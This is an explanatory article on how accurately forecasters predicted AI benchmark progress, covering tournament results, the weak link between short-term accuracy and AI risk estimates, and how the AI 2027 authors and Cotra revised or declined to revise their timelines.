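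Forecasters with strong general records and little specialist knowledge have missed most consistently. Many of their habits, such as expecting things to stay as they are and starting from how often something has happened before, suit the political questions on which they earned those records. These habits work badly when a quantity is growing exponentially and the past cases come from before the growth began. In such cases, a forecaster can extrapolate the trend instead, which is also a standard technique and has held up fairly well on benchmarks.

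### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

The 2022 tournament was partly designed to test whether the people who were right about benchmarks also agreed about the danger from AI, which would be a reason to give their views on it extra weight. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

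This means that neither optimists nor pessimists can claim the better record. Accuracy and beliefs about risk could still be related. With 38 questions, luck makes up a good part of each person's score, which would push any real correlation towards zero. Most of the questions also had nothing to do with AI.

The 2025 survey had the same result for timelines. According to Epoch AI, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Epoch AI also points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to be decades away, if they doubt that the scores measure progress towards it. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores can't settle whether the scores measure that progress.

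Lifland and Kokotajlo used the scores of their early forecasts in *AI 2027* to adjust the rest of the scenario. At 65% of the predicted pace, an event placed 24 months after publication would take 37 months, and at 75% it would take 32. Using the 65% figure, they calculated that the scenario's rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Scaling the dates by the early pace assumes that the later stages will be late in the same proportion as the early ones, which results from 2025 can't confirm.

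Cotra was more reluctant to adjust her forecasts. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she wouldn't automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme milestones just because easier ones had arrived early. She had chosen tasks that were simple to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI than most work.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.
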